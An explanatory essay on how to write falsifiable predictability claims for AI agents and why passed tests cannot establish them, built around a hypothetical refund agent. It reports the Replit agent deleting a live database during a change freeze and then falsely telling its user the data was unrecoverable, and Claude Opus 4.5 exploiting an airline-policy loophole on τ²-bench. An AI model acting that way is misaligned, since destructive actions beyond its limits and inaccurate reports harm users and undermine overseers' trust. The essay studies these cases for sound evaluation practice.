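# Testing the claim that a deployed AI agent is predictable outside the inputs that were tested

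## What it means to call an AI agent predictable

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as database commands or payments, over several steps. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle money. Somebody has to approve an agent before it goes into service, and the approval usually rests on the claim that the agent is predictable, meaning that it will behave in use as it behaved in testing. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because in use the agent will meet situations that no tester tried.

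In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to block all changes. According to SaaStr, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he found that he could (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible". Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's side. The popular explanation that the agent "panicked" at empty query results deserves little weight, because the agent itself produced it when Lemkin questioned it afterwards.

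### What an agent's input includes

It is natural to think of the input as the message a user types. For a chatbot that answers one question this is nearly right. An agent works in a loop. At step t the model receives a history hₜ, which holds its instructions, the messages so far, any stored memory and the results of earlier tool calls. It chooses an action aₜ. The environment returns a result oₜ, which depends on the action and on the state the environment happens to be in, and the history grows:

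hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

The fifth action can therefore depend on a database row that nobody mentioned in the instructions. So the *input* has to mean everything the agent's behaviour can depend on in a run: instructions, messages, memory, tool results and the state of the environment. In the Replit case, the warnings were in place throughout. According to SaaStr, a query returned nothing just before the deletion. The damage also depended on Replit's use of a single database for preview, testing and production at that time, which heise online's *Artificial intelligence* also reports. With separate databases, the same command could have deleted only test data.

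*Deployment* is the period in which the agent works on real cases with real effects. The *tested inputs* are those someone ran and checked beforehand. Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. It decides 100,000 requests a month by a written policy and can call a payment tool. Three customers send it the same sentence about a broken kettle. The first customer's order arrived yesterday, the second's has no delivery date on file, and the third customer also complained last week, so the agent's memory holds a note about her. Because the order data and memory differ, these are three inputs, and a test that contains the sentence covers at most one of them. Inputs can also change when customers do nothing. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe a flight database that returns the same fields after an update, but in a new order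 and with the dates in another format.

### Determinism, average success, reliability and safety

An agent is predictable to the extent that someone can tell, before a run, what it will do. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines AI predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as correct performance or safety. People often mistake four other properties for predictability.

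A deterministic system always does the same thing when given the same input, but it can still be hard to predict. Imagine a program that approves a refund if a checksum of the request's text, a number computed from all its characters, is even. A customer who does not know the rule can predict the answer no better than chance, and adding a comma may reverse it. Conversely, random choices can add up to a predictable total. If an agent picked 2% of requests at random for a second look, nobody could know in advance which ones it would pick, but in a month with 100,000 requests it would pick about 2,000, and the total would seldom differ from that by more than 100.

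Real agents are rarely deterministic anyway. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their test tasks five times with the "temperature", the setting that governs random choice among possible next words, at zero. Results still varied between runs. They point to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the number of other requests on the server at the same moment. (Reasoning models offer no such setting, so for those models ordinary random sampling may explain part of the variation.)

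Test reports usually lead with average success. Zhou and colleagues describe six imaginary self-driving cars, each of which succeeds in 62.5% of driving conditions. The first fails on winding roads and the second fails in fog, so a passenger can decide whether to get in by checking the map or looking out of the window. For the third and fourth, the passenger has to do both. The failures of the last two follow no simple pattern in either the road or the fog. All six cars would get the same average score, but a careful passenger could safely use only some of them.

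A predictable system does not have to perform well, either. Zhou and colleagues also describe a program that sends consumer complaints to one of five departments and always picks a wrong one. Its success rate is zero, and anyone can predict with certainty that it will send the next complaint to the wrong department.

Reliability comes closer to predictability. In engineering, a reliable system keeps performing as required over repeated runs and under ordinary disturbances. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their consistency score does not measure success. An agent that succeeds at a task in a share p of repeated runs scores (2p − 1)². If it handles the same refund request correctly in three runs out of five, it scores 0.04, but it scores a perfect 1 if it either passes or fails all five. The paper uses "predictability" more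 narrowly than usual, to mean whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. An outside observer with good records could easily forecast an agent's behavior even if its stated confidence often failed to match its results.

The distinction between reliability and average success matters in practice. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only a little while accuracy rose much more. They tested the models on two benchmarks, with one software framework for each, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

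Safety concerns how much harm the agent can do. An agent that wipes the database whenever a query comes back empty is perfectly predictable and very dangerous. Erratic behavior may hurt nobody if the agent has no power to change anything. Replit's main remedy after July 2025 was to separate the development database from the live one, which made the loss of live data much less likely but did not make the agent's choice of commands any easier to foresee.

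### Predictable to whom, and in what respect

The checksum program is a coin toss to the customer and an open book to its programmer. Predictability always depends on who is predicting and on what that person knows. Zhou and colleagues build this into their mathematics. They begin with a scoring rule S, which penalises bad probability forecasts. A common one is the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability of an event and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect. They then define the unpredictability of a system, relative to a family F of predictors, as

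Q(F) = min E[S(p̂, v)]

Here p̂ is a predictor, v is the outcome, E is the average over cases, and the minimum is taken over all predictors in F. Q is the lowest average penalty that any available forecaster can achieve. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and nothing the forecasters can observe separates the successes from the failures, their best forecast is 70% every time, which gives an average penalty of 0.21. For the checksum program, Q is 0.25 if the forecasters cannot work out the rule and 0 if they have the code.

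Real data show the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues report an earlier study of agents that competed on navigation tasks in a simulated arena. Forecasts based on the overall success rate of all agents scored 0.248, and forecasts based on each agent's own success rate scored 0.176. A model that also used three facts about the task, such as the size and distance of the reward, reached 0.154. The agents were the same in all three cases, and only the information used to make the forecasts changed.

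People without such help forecast poorly. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, summarised by Zhou and colleagues, ordinary participants predicted when an AI system would succeed. They scored about 0.25 on average, the same as someone who answered "50%" to every question, while a calibrated predictor scored 0.15 (lower is better). Participants judged the system as they would judge a person, so they lost trust in it after one mistake on a question they found easy. When a manager decides whether to approve an agent, their feeling of knowing how it behaves may therefore be a very poor forecast. Lemkin's team, by its own account, never imagined that the preview and live databases were the same.

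The other thing to settle is the level of description. One can try to predict an agent's exact words, the actions it takes, or only whether it keeps a given rule, and the answers may differ widely for the same agent. Suppose the program that sorts complaints picks among the five departments at random. A forecaster who has to name the department will be right 20% of the time. A forecaster who only has to say whether the choice is correct can answer "wrong" every time and be right 80% of the time. (Zhou and colleagues give this program a predictability of 0.20, although their definition asks the second question. It looks like a slip, and an easy one to make.)

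Rabanser and colleagues found that when real agents repeated a task, they tended to use similar kinds of action but in varying order. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the kinds of action well, but not their order. The shop needs to know whether its refund agent will pay out $900 without asking, but not how it will phrase an apology.

### Claims that an observation can refute

A statement about what an agent will do on all inputs of some kind has the same logical form as "all swans are white", the example that the philosopher Karl Popper used in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the first chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). Popper pointed out an asymmetry in such universal statements. No number of observed white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black swan disproves it. He concluded that a statement is empirical only if it is falsifiable,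 meaning that some possible observation would refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because it fits every kind of weather. "The agent generally behaves as intended" is close to unfalsifiable, since almost any log file is compatible with it.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform a negligible fraction of those multiplications during its working life, but its users need all of them to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform. Dijkstra meant his claim for mechanisms that the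 tester treats as a black box, and his remedy was to examine their internal structure.

Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that the remark has limits, since a tester can check every input of a function that has only a few, and a passed test does settle the matter for the input tested. The second point does not always hold for agents. If the same request can produce approval on three runs and denial on two, one passed run does not settle the matter for that input.

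Popper went further than Dijkstra and held that passed tests do not make a universal statement even probable. Few statisticians would fully agree, and for agents there is good reason not to. The requests a shop's agent receives in a given month form a finite population, and a random sample of them carries information about how often the agent goes wrong in that population. Calculation and proof can establish how much information the sample carries and what a list of passed tests leaves open.

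A counterexample refutes a claim less automatically than the swan example suggests, because, as Popper admitted, one can always save the claim by changing a definition or adding an excuse. Dijkstra, in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), mocked programmers who defend a failed program by explaining that it went wrong only in a very special case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted an excuse if it yields a new prediction that could itself fail. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, for example, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet. They used this proposal to predict where the planet would be, and they found Neptune. Suppose the refund agent pays $900 with no approval on file. An engineer can check the excuse that the approval system was down and saved the record late,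 but not the excuse that the customer was unusual, unless the claim excluded such customers before the payment.

### Four claims about the refund agent

The shop's managers want to rely on four statements:

- Claim 1 (never): the agent never pays a refund above $200 without recorded staff approval.
- Claim 2 (rate): it breaks the written policy in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests in the domain, which is the set of inputs the claim covers.
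- Claim 3 (stability): rewording a request without changing its facts changes the decision in at most 1% of cases.
- Claim 4 (forecast): the estimate, made before release, of the share of requests the agent passes to staff will be within a factor of 1.5 of the first month's share.

Each claim still needs more exact wording, but different evidence would count against each one. A single unapproved payment of $201 would disprove Claim 1. Claim 2 allows isolated failures, up to just under 100 violations a month if all 100,000 monthly requests fall in the domain. Testing Claim 3 requires pairs of requests, and the tester should also run identical wordings twice, since some decisions may change without any rewording. Claim 4 concerns a monthly total, so it can hold however unpredictable the decisions about individual customers are. None of the four claims guarantees good service. An agent that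 refused every request would satisfy Claims 1 and 3, though it would violate Claim 2 if the written policy entitles more than a handful of customers to their money.

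## Write the claim so that it can be proved wrong

The claim "The agent behaves predictably in production" is too vague to be proved wrong, because it doesn't specify how many errors are allowed or which version of the model it covers. Suppose an approval memo makes this claim about a refund agent, and in its second week the agent pays a customer $900 that nobody approved. The memo's author can reply that one bad payment among tens of thousands of decisions still counts as predictable, or that the vendor had updated the model the night before.

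A claimant has to name the exact system, the domain, the behavior, the quantity, the period and the predictor so that the claim can be proved wrong. The claim also needs a grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether a run shows the behavior. Before the test, the claimant has to state a falsifying condition, which is an observation that would make them withdraw the claim.

### What the claim has to name

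The system includes both the language model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it. CORE-Bench is a benchmark that tests agents on reproducing scientific results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that after the benchmark's testers published a score for the model Claude Opus 4.5, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that the same model did drastically better with a different scaffold. They confirmed his results, which also depended on correcting a few grading errors. A claim that named only "Opus 4.5" would have covered two systems with very different abilities.

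The same model name may later refer to a different model. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, points out that companies update most large language models continuously, so even the team that ran an experiment may be unable to repeat it. The shop should record the model's version identifier, the full instructions, the refund policy, the tools, the memory settings and the limits on the payment account. It can detect edits to the files it controls by storing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character is different. R1 will refer to this frozen configuration.

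Readers also need to know which parts of the product the testers left out. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that every safety claim in a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, come with a scope statement. The statement would give the version tested, the test environment, the components present and the remaining uncertainty. In their invented example, a paper claims that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts about weapons of mass destruction. Its scope statement discloses that the testers disabled the safety filters, ran the model offline without any agent software, and never estimated how often the judging models erred. A reader who wanted to apply the result to an agent with tools would see that the test did not cover one.

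A person or program must be able to tell whether an input is in the domain before seeing what the agent does. "Every refund request that arrives through the web form" meets this requirement, and in the shop's case it covers all 100,000 monthly requests, including those from customers trying to trick the agent. "Requests the agent can understand" doesn't meet it, because a tester can find out which requests are excluded only by seeing the agent fail on them.

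The behavior is hard to define well. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, argues that an attacker can often violate the property people care about while respecting its written definition. To stop attackers from running their own code, developers may block a list of dangerous system calls, but an attacker who finds a route missing from the list can still run the code. The refund agent could do something similar without malice. If "a refund above $200" means a single payment, the agent could pay $150 twice on the same order without violating Claim 1. The shop should define a refund as the total paid on one order.

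A quantity needs a denominator, since 1 violation per 1,000 requests and 1 per 1,000 customers are different limits. It also needs a time period, because requests after a holiday sale may not resemble those in a quiet month. The predictor matters most for Claim 4, which should specify who makes the estimate and what information they may use, for instance the operations team using the test results and last year's request records. The other three claims are themselves predictions, and anyone can apply them.

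### From one vague sentence to four claims

*How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) documents a real claim that was rewritten this way. AITRAP is an online platform where language-model agents explore problem areas and post claims about the platform itself. On 19 October 2026, a participant claimed that most "bridges", posts that link one problem area to another, would remain attached to a single family of posts. Five of the nine bridges recorded by the next day did so.

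Nobody could have judged the first version of the claim, because it did not define a bridge or membership of the family, or say which data would be used to test it. Over three days other agents filed three challenges, and the claimant tightened the wording after each one. The final version set a threshold of 50%, to be tested on the first snapshot with at least 20 bridges, and required the claimant to concede if no such snapshot appeared by 25 November. The first qualifying snapshot, on 25 October, contained 79 bridges, of which 9 belonged to the family. The claimant withdrew the claim and gave up the stake. This is one claim on one small platform, reported by people involved in it, but it illustrates how much of a usable definition may have to come from critics.

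The shop can start from "the agent behaves predictably in production" and replace the loosest words first. "The agent" becomes R1. "In production" becomes web-form requests for as long as R1 stays in service. That leaves "behaves predictably", which no edit can rescue, because different people at the shop mean different things by it. The finance director worries about large payments, the compliance officer about breaches of policy, the head of customer service about two customers with the same problem getting different answers, and the staffing manager about how many cases will land on her team. Each concern needs its own claim:

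- Claim 1 (never): R1 never pays more than $200 in total on one order unless the approval system holds a staff approval with an earlier timestamp.
- Claim 2 (rate): R1 breaks the written policy in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests a month, as judged by two trained staff members, with a third to settle disagreements.
- Claim 3 (stability): when a staff member rewords a request without changing its facts, R1's decision to approve or not changes in at most 1% of cases, over and above the changes that occur when R1 handles identical wording twice.
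- Claim 4 (forecast): before release, the operations team estimates that R1 will pass 6% of requests to staff, and the first month's share will be within a factor of 1.5 of that, so between 4% and 9%.

### What refutes a "never" claim

A single unapproved payment refutes Claim 1, although Popper was more cautious about single observations than his swan example suggests. He wrote in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a few stray observations do not refute a theory, and that scientists should wait for an effect they can reproduce. That could be hard with an agent that behaves a little differently on every run. But when a colleague asked how often an effect has to recur, Popper answered that sometimes it need not recur at all. If someone reports white ravens in a New York zoo and the birds have since died, a doubter can still question witnesses and check documents. A payment record and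 an approval log are such documents, so the shop does not have to make the agent repeat its mistake.

People often write "cannot" when they have evidence only for "does not". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives model sentences such as "System X cannot connect to external databases or internet endpoints" and calls for an inspection of the mechanism, or attacks on it, as evidence. A "cannot" claim is stronger than a "does not" claim and easier to refute. If an inspector finds that the payment tool accepts a $900 instruction with no approval attached, then "R1 cannot pay $900 without approval" is false, even if R1 has never tried. That discovery would not refute Claim 1.

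### What refutes a rate

Claim 2 can be read in two ways. On the first, it is about the decisions R1 actually made in a given month. We can then test it by counting, and 100 violations among 100,000 requests refute it. The AITRAP verdict was of this kind, because the claimant counted every bridge in the snapshot.

Managers usually want to know about future months too, so they need a claim about R1's tendency, the probability that it breaks the policy on a request from the domain. No finite run of outcomes logically contradicts a probability. For example, an agent with a violation probability of 1 in 10,000 could break the policy ten times in a row, though the chance is only 1 in 10⁴⁰.

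Popper regarded this as a serious threat to his own theory. Probability statements seemed to rule out nothing observable, because a defender can always describe a strange run of results as a small part of some longer, normal run. Yet physicists routinely test and discard such statements. Popper proposed that scientists agree, as a methodological rule, to treat extremely improbable results as if the theory forbade them, and never to attribute a deviation they can reproduce at will to a series of coincidences.

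The shop can adopt a similar rule. Suppose it draws 2,000 requests at random from the month and has staff grade R1's decisions. If the true violation rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a sample would contain two violations on average, and only about 0.45% of samples would contain seven or more. The shop announces that seven or more violations will refute the claim. To follow Popper more closely, it could also require seven or more in a second, fresh sample. Both samples would reach seven by chance only about once in 50,000 attempts. However, an agent that breaks the policy three times as often as the claim permits would reach seven in a single sample about 39% of the time and in both samples only about 15% of the time, so the stricter rule would miss it more often. A larger sample would catch it more often.

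Testers have to fix the cut-off before anyone sees the results. Its exact position matters a good deal with 2,000 requests. A shop that accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting a true claim would set the limit at six violations, while one that accepts only a 0.1% risk would set it at nine. Someone who chose the risk after seeing seven violations could reach either verdict. Popper thought the exact cut-off hardly mattered in physics, where a gas contains so many molecules that a stricter or looser standard gives almost the same limits. Lei and Lei name a related weakness in their own criterion, which compared a percentage with the threshold without any rule for uncertainty.

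### What refutes a stability claim or a forecast

Claim 3 needs a baseline, because agents vary even when nobody changes the wording. Suppose R1 approves a request with probability p in the customer's words and with probability q after the rewording. One run of each wording will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the customer's wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the new wording with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two from the disagreement between wordings gives

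excess = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The excess is 0 if the rewording makes no difference, even if the agent is erratic, and 1 if the rewording always reverses the decision. Claim 3 limits the average excess over requests to 1%.

The tester has to run each wording twice. If R1 approved the original request half the time, a second run would disagree with it half the time, whatever the second wording was. Comparing the rewording only with reruns of the original would therefore show no excess disagreement, even if the rewording raised the approval rate from 50% to 90%. Suppose that in a test of 2,000 requests, decisions differ in 6% of cases between wordings and in 3% between runs of the same wording. The excess is three percentage points, with a standard error of at most about 0.7, which is enough to refute Claim 3. Without the reruns, the tester would have attributed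 the full 6% to the wording, twice the excess.

Claim 4 fails if R1 passes less than 4% or more than 9% of the first month's requests to staff. With 100,000 requests, chance alone typically moves a 6% share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the shop needs no statistical test. The staffing manager might welcome a share of 2%, but it would still refute the claim, because R1 would be deciding thousands of requests that everyone had expected a person to see. When forecasters give a separate probability for each request, the claimant states the worst average score that the claim allows, such as a Brier score of 0.15, and any higher score refutes the claim.

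### How people rescue a claim that has failed

Defenders of a failed theory can save it with new excuses or changed definitions. Popper pointed out that they can also question the experimenter's honesty or competence, or find fault with whoever derived the prediction. He concluded that wording alone never makes a theory falsifiable, and that its defenders also have to decide not to save it in these ways.

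After the $900 payment, an engineer might say that nobody meant the domain to include orders paid with gift cards. A manager might call the payment a goodwill credit rather than a refund. Either explanation would keep Claim 1 true by narrowing it. If the team did this after every failure, Claim 1 would cover only the requests on which R1 had not yet failed.

Blaming an old version is different because it may be correct. If the hash of the system that made the payment does not match R1, the payment does not refute a claim about R1. But an engineer who uses this defense also has to accept that the shop was running a system it had no claim about, so the approval had lapsed before the payment was made.

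A claim hedged with words such as "generally", "typically" or "under normal conditions" doesn't need to be rescued from counterexamples, because it can accommodate them. The claim that R1 "generally" follows the policy is compatible with 50 violations a month, and might be compatible with 5,000. Supporting evidence is therefore easy to collect but weak. Popper's *Science as Falsification* uses astrology as its example of a practice that has a great many observations behind it but still falls short of scientific standards.

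Some precise claims also can't be refuted. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure but can never establish that it is secure. Nobody can therefore refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security, because that would take a system known to be secure without it. "R1 would be unsafe without its second reviewing model" is a claim of this kind. The shop could instead claim that removing the reviewer would at least double the violations on a fixed set of 2,000 requests, which an experiment could prove wrong.

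Missing records also make a claim harder to prove wrong. Mossel, writing about claims that language models make scientific discoveries, complains that researchers seldom publish their failed attempts or their full transcripts with the model. If a shop logs only completed refunds, its logs won't show the requests that R1 wrongly refused.

A claim can also survive testing because it is too easy to satisfy. Before approving the four claims, the managers should check whether two useless agents would satisfy them. One refuses every request. The other passes every request to staff, which would satisfy Claims 1 and 3, and probably Claim 2 if the policy allows staff to decide any case. Claim 4 rules out this second agent only because the operations team forecast 6% rather than 100%. The shop can rule out both agents by adding a minimum, for example that R1 itself approves at least 95% of the requests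 under $200 that the policy entitles customers to.

### When the test may be at fault

Suppose R1 pays $350 without approval in a simulated shop. The result counts against Claim 1 only if several other things are true. The simulator has to store approvals the way the real system does, the grader has to read the log correctly, and the testers have to have loaded R1 and not last month's version. Let C stand for the claim and S, G and V for the assumptions about simulator, grader and version:

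If C, S, G and V are all true, no violation appears. A violation appears, so at least one of them is false.

When a prediction fails, logic alone does not show which assumption is wrong, a difficulty philosophers call the Duhem-Quine problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* says that the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist can never test a hypothesis in isolation, only together with a group of others, and that the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to all knowledge. After the success with Neptune, astronomers tried the same response to an oddity in Mercury's orbit, proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. This time no such planet turned up, and the oddity remained unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity replaced Newton's theory.

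Anthropic describes a case from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test as written but found a better solution for the user. According to the company's system card, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, the airline's policy forbade changes to basic-economy flights, and the agent had to refuse the change to pass. The model worked out that a passenger could upgrade to another cabin and then change the flight. When Anthropic reworded the policy to state that its purpose was to block every way of changing the flight, the model stopped using the loophole.

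One could blame the agent, the policy or the grader for that failed test unless the airline's claim specified whether the agent follows the policy's exact wording or fulfills its purpose. The grader was wrong if the claim was about the wording, and the agent was wrong if it was about the purpose.

Other disputes need checks that the shop agrees on beforehand. Lei and Lei did not use their counting program to classify the 79 bridges until it had reproduced the known labels of the nine earliest ones. The first version failed because it compared an eight-character abbreviation with full identifiers. Nothing matched, so it counted 0 of the 79 bridges as members of the family. The correct count would have led to the same verdict, but the reported number was false. They also note that such a check can expose a faulty program but not a faulty definition.

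The shop could require its grader to correctly classify 200 past decisions that staff have already judged, including 100 known violations. But when the claimed violation rate is small, even a good grader's errors can invalidate the test. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 500 correct decisions would report about 200 violations a month for an agent that made none, twice the number that refutes Claim 2. So staff should review every flagged decision, and a random sample of the others in case the grader also misses violations. Engineers can check the simulator by replaying the failed request in a copy of the real payment system that moves no money, and check the version by comparing hashes.

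A failure has to count against the claim unless the engineers demonstrate a specific fault in the grader, the simulator or the version by a deadline. The shop might give them five working days. Without a deadline, they can avoid conceding that the claim is wrong for years by saying they are still investigating the simulator. The engineers also have to apply the same checks to a random sample of passed runs. If they re-examine only the failures and discard three out of ten because of simulator faults, the reported failure rate falls by 30%, while the same faults may be hiding failures among the passes.

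### When it is legitimate to revise a claim

The shop can reasonably revise a domain that it drew badly, because nobody can foresee every kind of request, and people often discover from a counterexample where the domain should have ended. Böhme recommends that security researchers deliberately work this way, by looking for evidence against a system's security, repairing both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and then looking again. He takes the idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that even mathematical theorems develop through proofs and refutations.

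The objection is sound, and the shop can meet it by keeping records. It may revise a claim whenever it likes, but the revised version is a new claim with its own date and number, and it needs new evidence. The old claim stays on record as refuted. Popper similarly allowed scientists to change their definitions, but required them to examine the altered theory as if it were new.

Narrowing the domain after a test requires new evidence, because failures can cluster by chance. Suppose a test finds seven violations, and the shop sorts its requests into 20 equally common categories. Even if the violations had nothing to do with category, there would be about a 70% chance that at least two fell into the same one. The engineers could remove that category from the domain, recalculate from the old test and report a lower violation rate, although R1 would be as likely to break the policy as before.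 A new sample from the remaining categories would expose the mistake, because violations would continue at the old rate.

Changes to a claim are less suspect when they are made before the deciding data arrive. The AITRAP claimant fixed the final wording 3.4 days before the snapshot that refuted it. Lei and Lei still decline to call the claim preregistered in the strict sense, because the claimant had already seen the first bridges. They could have excused the failure by pointing to the platform's change of rewards on 21 October. By 25 October the total number of bridges had grown 8.8-fold, while the number in the family had grown only 1.8-fold. They published this explanation as a hypothesis and did not change the verdict. For future claims, they advise stating in advance which version of the reward rules the claim assumes. The shop could likewise limit Claim 2 to the current refund policy,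 provided that it does so before the policy changes.

A claimant may also narrow a claim because there is too little evidence for it, even if nobody has refuted it. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this right-scaling. In their invented example, they treat 90 days of operation without a rise in incidents as background information, not as grounds for release.

If the shop revises the claim, for whatever reason, it must also change its software to match. For example, if the revised claim excludes orders paid with gift cards, the web form must send those orders to staff instead of to R1. Otherwise R1 will keep deciding them, and the risk will remain even though the claim no longer covers it.

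## See why a list of passed tests is not enough

Suppose the shop runs 10,000 test requests on R1, and R1 passes all of them. The four claims also cover requests that nobody ran, so R1 could still break any of the claims in its first week. Better test cases or more careful graders would not change this.

### Two agents that pass the same tests

Let T be any finite list of test inputs, and let x be an input in the domain that is not on the list. Take an agent A that behaves properly on every input, and define another agent B:

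B(input) = A(input) if the input is not x, and a forbidden action if it is x

Suppose agents A and B behave the same on every input except x, which is not in the test set T. They produce the same results on every test in T, so a tester who has only those results cannot know which agent produced them. Adding x to the tests does not solve the problem, because another agent could differ from A on any other untested input. If the agents act partly at random, A(input) stands for the probabilities of A's possible actions on that input, and B has the same probabilities everywhere except at x.

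A programmer could build B from R1 by adding one line that pays $900 whenever the order number is 7,318,204. An ordinary mistake can also produce such a pair. Suppose all 10,000 test orders were in dollars. One agent converts each amount into dollars before comparing it with the $200 limit, while the other compares the number without converting it. They handle every test order identically. Then a British customer asks for a refund of £180, which is worth more than $200. The agent that converts currencies asks staff for approval. The other pays without asking, so Claim 1 is false.

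*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) describes two programs small enough to check by hand. Both read four yes-or-no answers. One acts if answers 1 and 3 match, and the other acts if answers 2 and 4 match. The programs agree on eight of the 16 possible inputs. The test set consists of exactly those eight, so it cannot tell the programs apart. Yet it is fairly demanding, since it exposes every faulty version of the first program made by changing a single "doesn't matter" in its rules to "yes" or "no".

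The same thing can happen with statistical models. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* describes a 2026 experiment in which two models, built for it, made identical predictions in testing. When an input that had been dormant in the tests became active, one model's accuracy was 0.82 and the other's was 0.41.

### How many inputs there are

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of possible messages of exactly 50 tokens is

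100,000⁵⁰ = (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

A machine running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10²⁶ by now. Most of the possible messages are gibberish, but even if a customer might plausibly write only one in every 10¹⁵⁰, that would leave 10¹⁰⁰ plausible messages.

The message is also only part of R1's input. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an order, such as whether it has arrived and whether the customer paid by gift card, multiply the number of inputs by about a million. R1's own actions add more possibilities. If it can choose among ten actions at each of ten steps, it has 10 billion possible sequences of actions. Symons and Horner argued that the number of paths through an ordinary program grows exponentially with its branches, and that running tests in parallel cannot keep up. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) applies their argument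 to language models.

### When a finite test set is conclusive

The exception Wayne pointed out is a domain small enough to test every input. Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky (1982), in *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, call this exhaustive testing, and say it is the only way of running a program that guarantees it is correct. The shop could test its payment tool this way if the tool is ordinary code that reads only an amount of up to $1,000, in whole cents, and whether an approval exists. A computer can run all 200,000 cases in seconds. The shop could not test R1 this way, because R1 reads free text and may act differently on the same input.

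A smaller test set can also be conclusive under certain conditions, which Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) worked out in *Toward a theory of test data selection*. They considered a *criterion*, a rule that says which sets of inputs count as an adequate test. "At least one request for every paragraph of the refund policy" is a criterion, and many different sets satisfy it. A set passes if the program behaves correctly on every input in it. They defined two properties:

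- A criterion is *reliable* if all the sets that satisfy it give the same verdict, so that either all of them pass or all of them fail.
- A criterion is *valid* if, whenever the program fails on some input in the domain, at least one set that satisfies the criterion fails.

If a criterion is both reliable and valid, and the program passes one test set that satisfies it, then the program is correct on the whole domain. Suppose the program failed on some input. Because the criterion is valid, the program would fail some test set that satisfies it. Because the criterion is reliable, the program would then fail every such set, which contradicts its having passed one.

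So a finite list of passed tests can prove correctness, provided somebody has shown that the criterion for choosing them is both reliable and valid. Reliability alone is worth very little. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, cite a result by Weyuker and Ostrand that every criterion is either reliable or valid for any given program. If a criterion is not valid, the program has a fault that none of the criterion's test sets can expose. All those sets pass, and because their results agree, the criterion counts as reliable. If the agent that ignores currencies has no other fault, the criterion "any 500 orders in dollars" is reliable for it. The agent could pass 500 new dollar orders every week without the shop ever discovering that it mishandles orders in pounds.

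*Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* (Howden, 1976) proves that no algorithm can produce, for every program, a test set that is certain to reveal an error if the program has one. Such a set always exists, because one failing input is enough for a faulty program and any set will do for a correct one. But if an algorithm could always find such a set, we could use it to determine whether any given program is correct, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

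Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example of how hard it can be to tell whether even one program is safe. The program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Test runs of up to a million steps show nothing wrong. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when Pérez-Acle wrote.

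These theorems do not strictly apply to R1, because it can read only a limited amount of text and take a limited number of steps. Its domain is therefore finite, and exhaustive testing is possible in principle. Pérez-Acle shows that a time limit makes every such question decidable, but that a checker that is always right must still run for essentially the whole limit on some programs. In practice, R1 has too many possible inputs for testers to try them all.

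### Bridging assumptions

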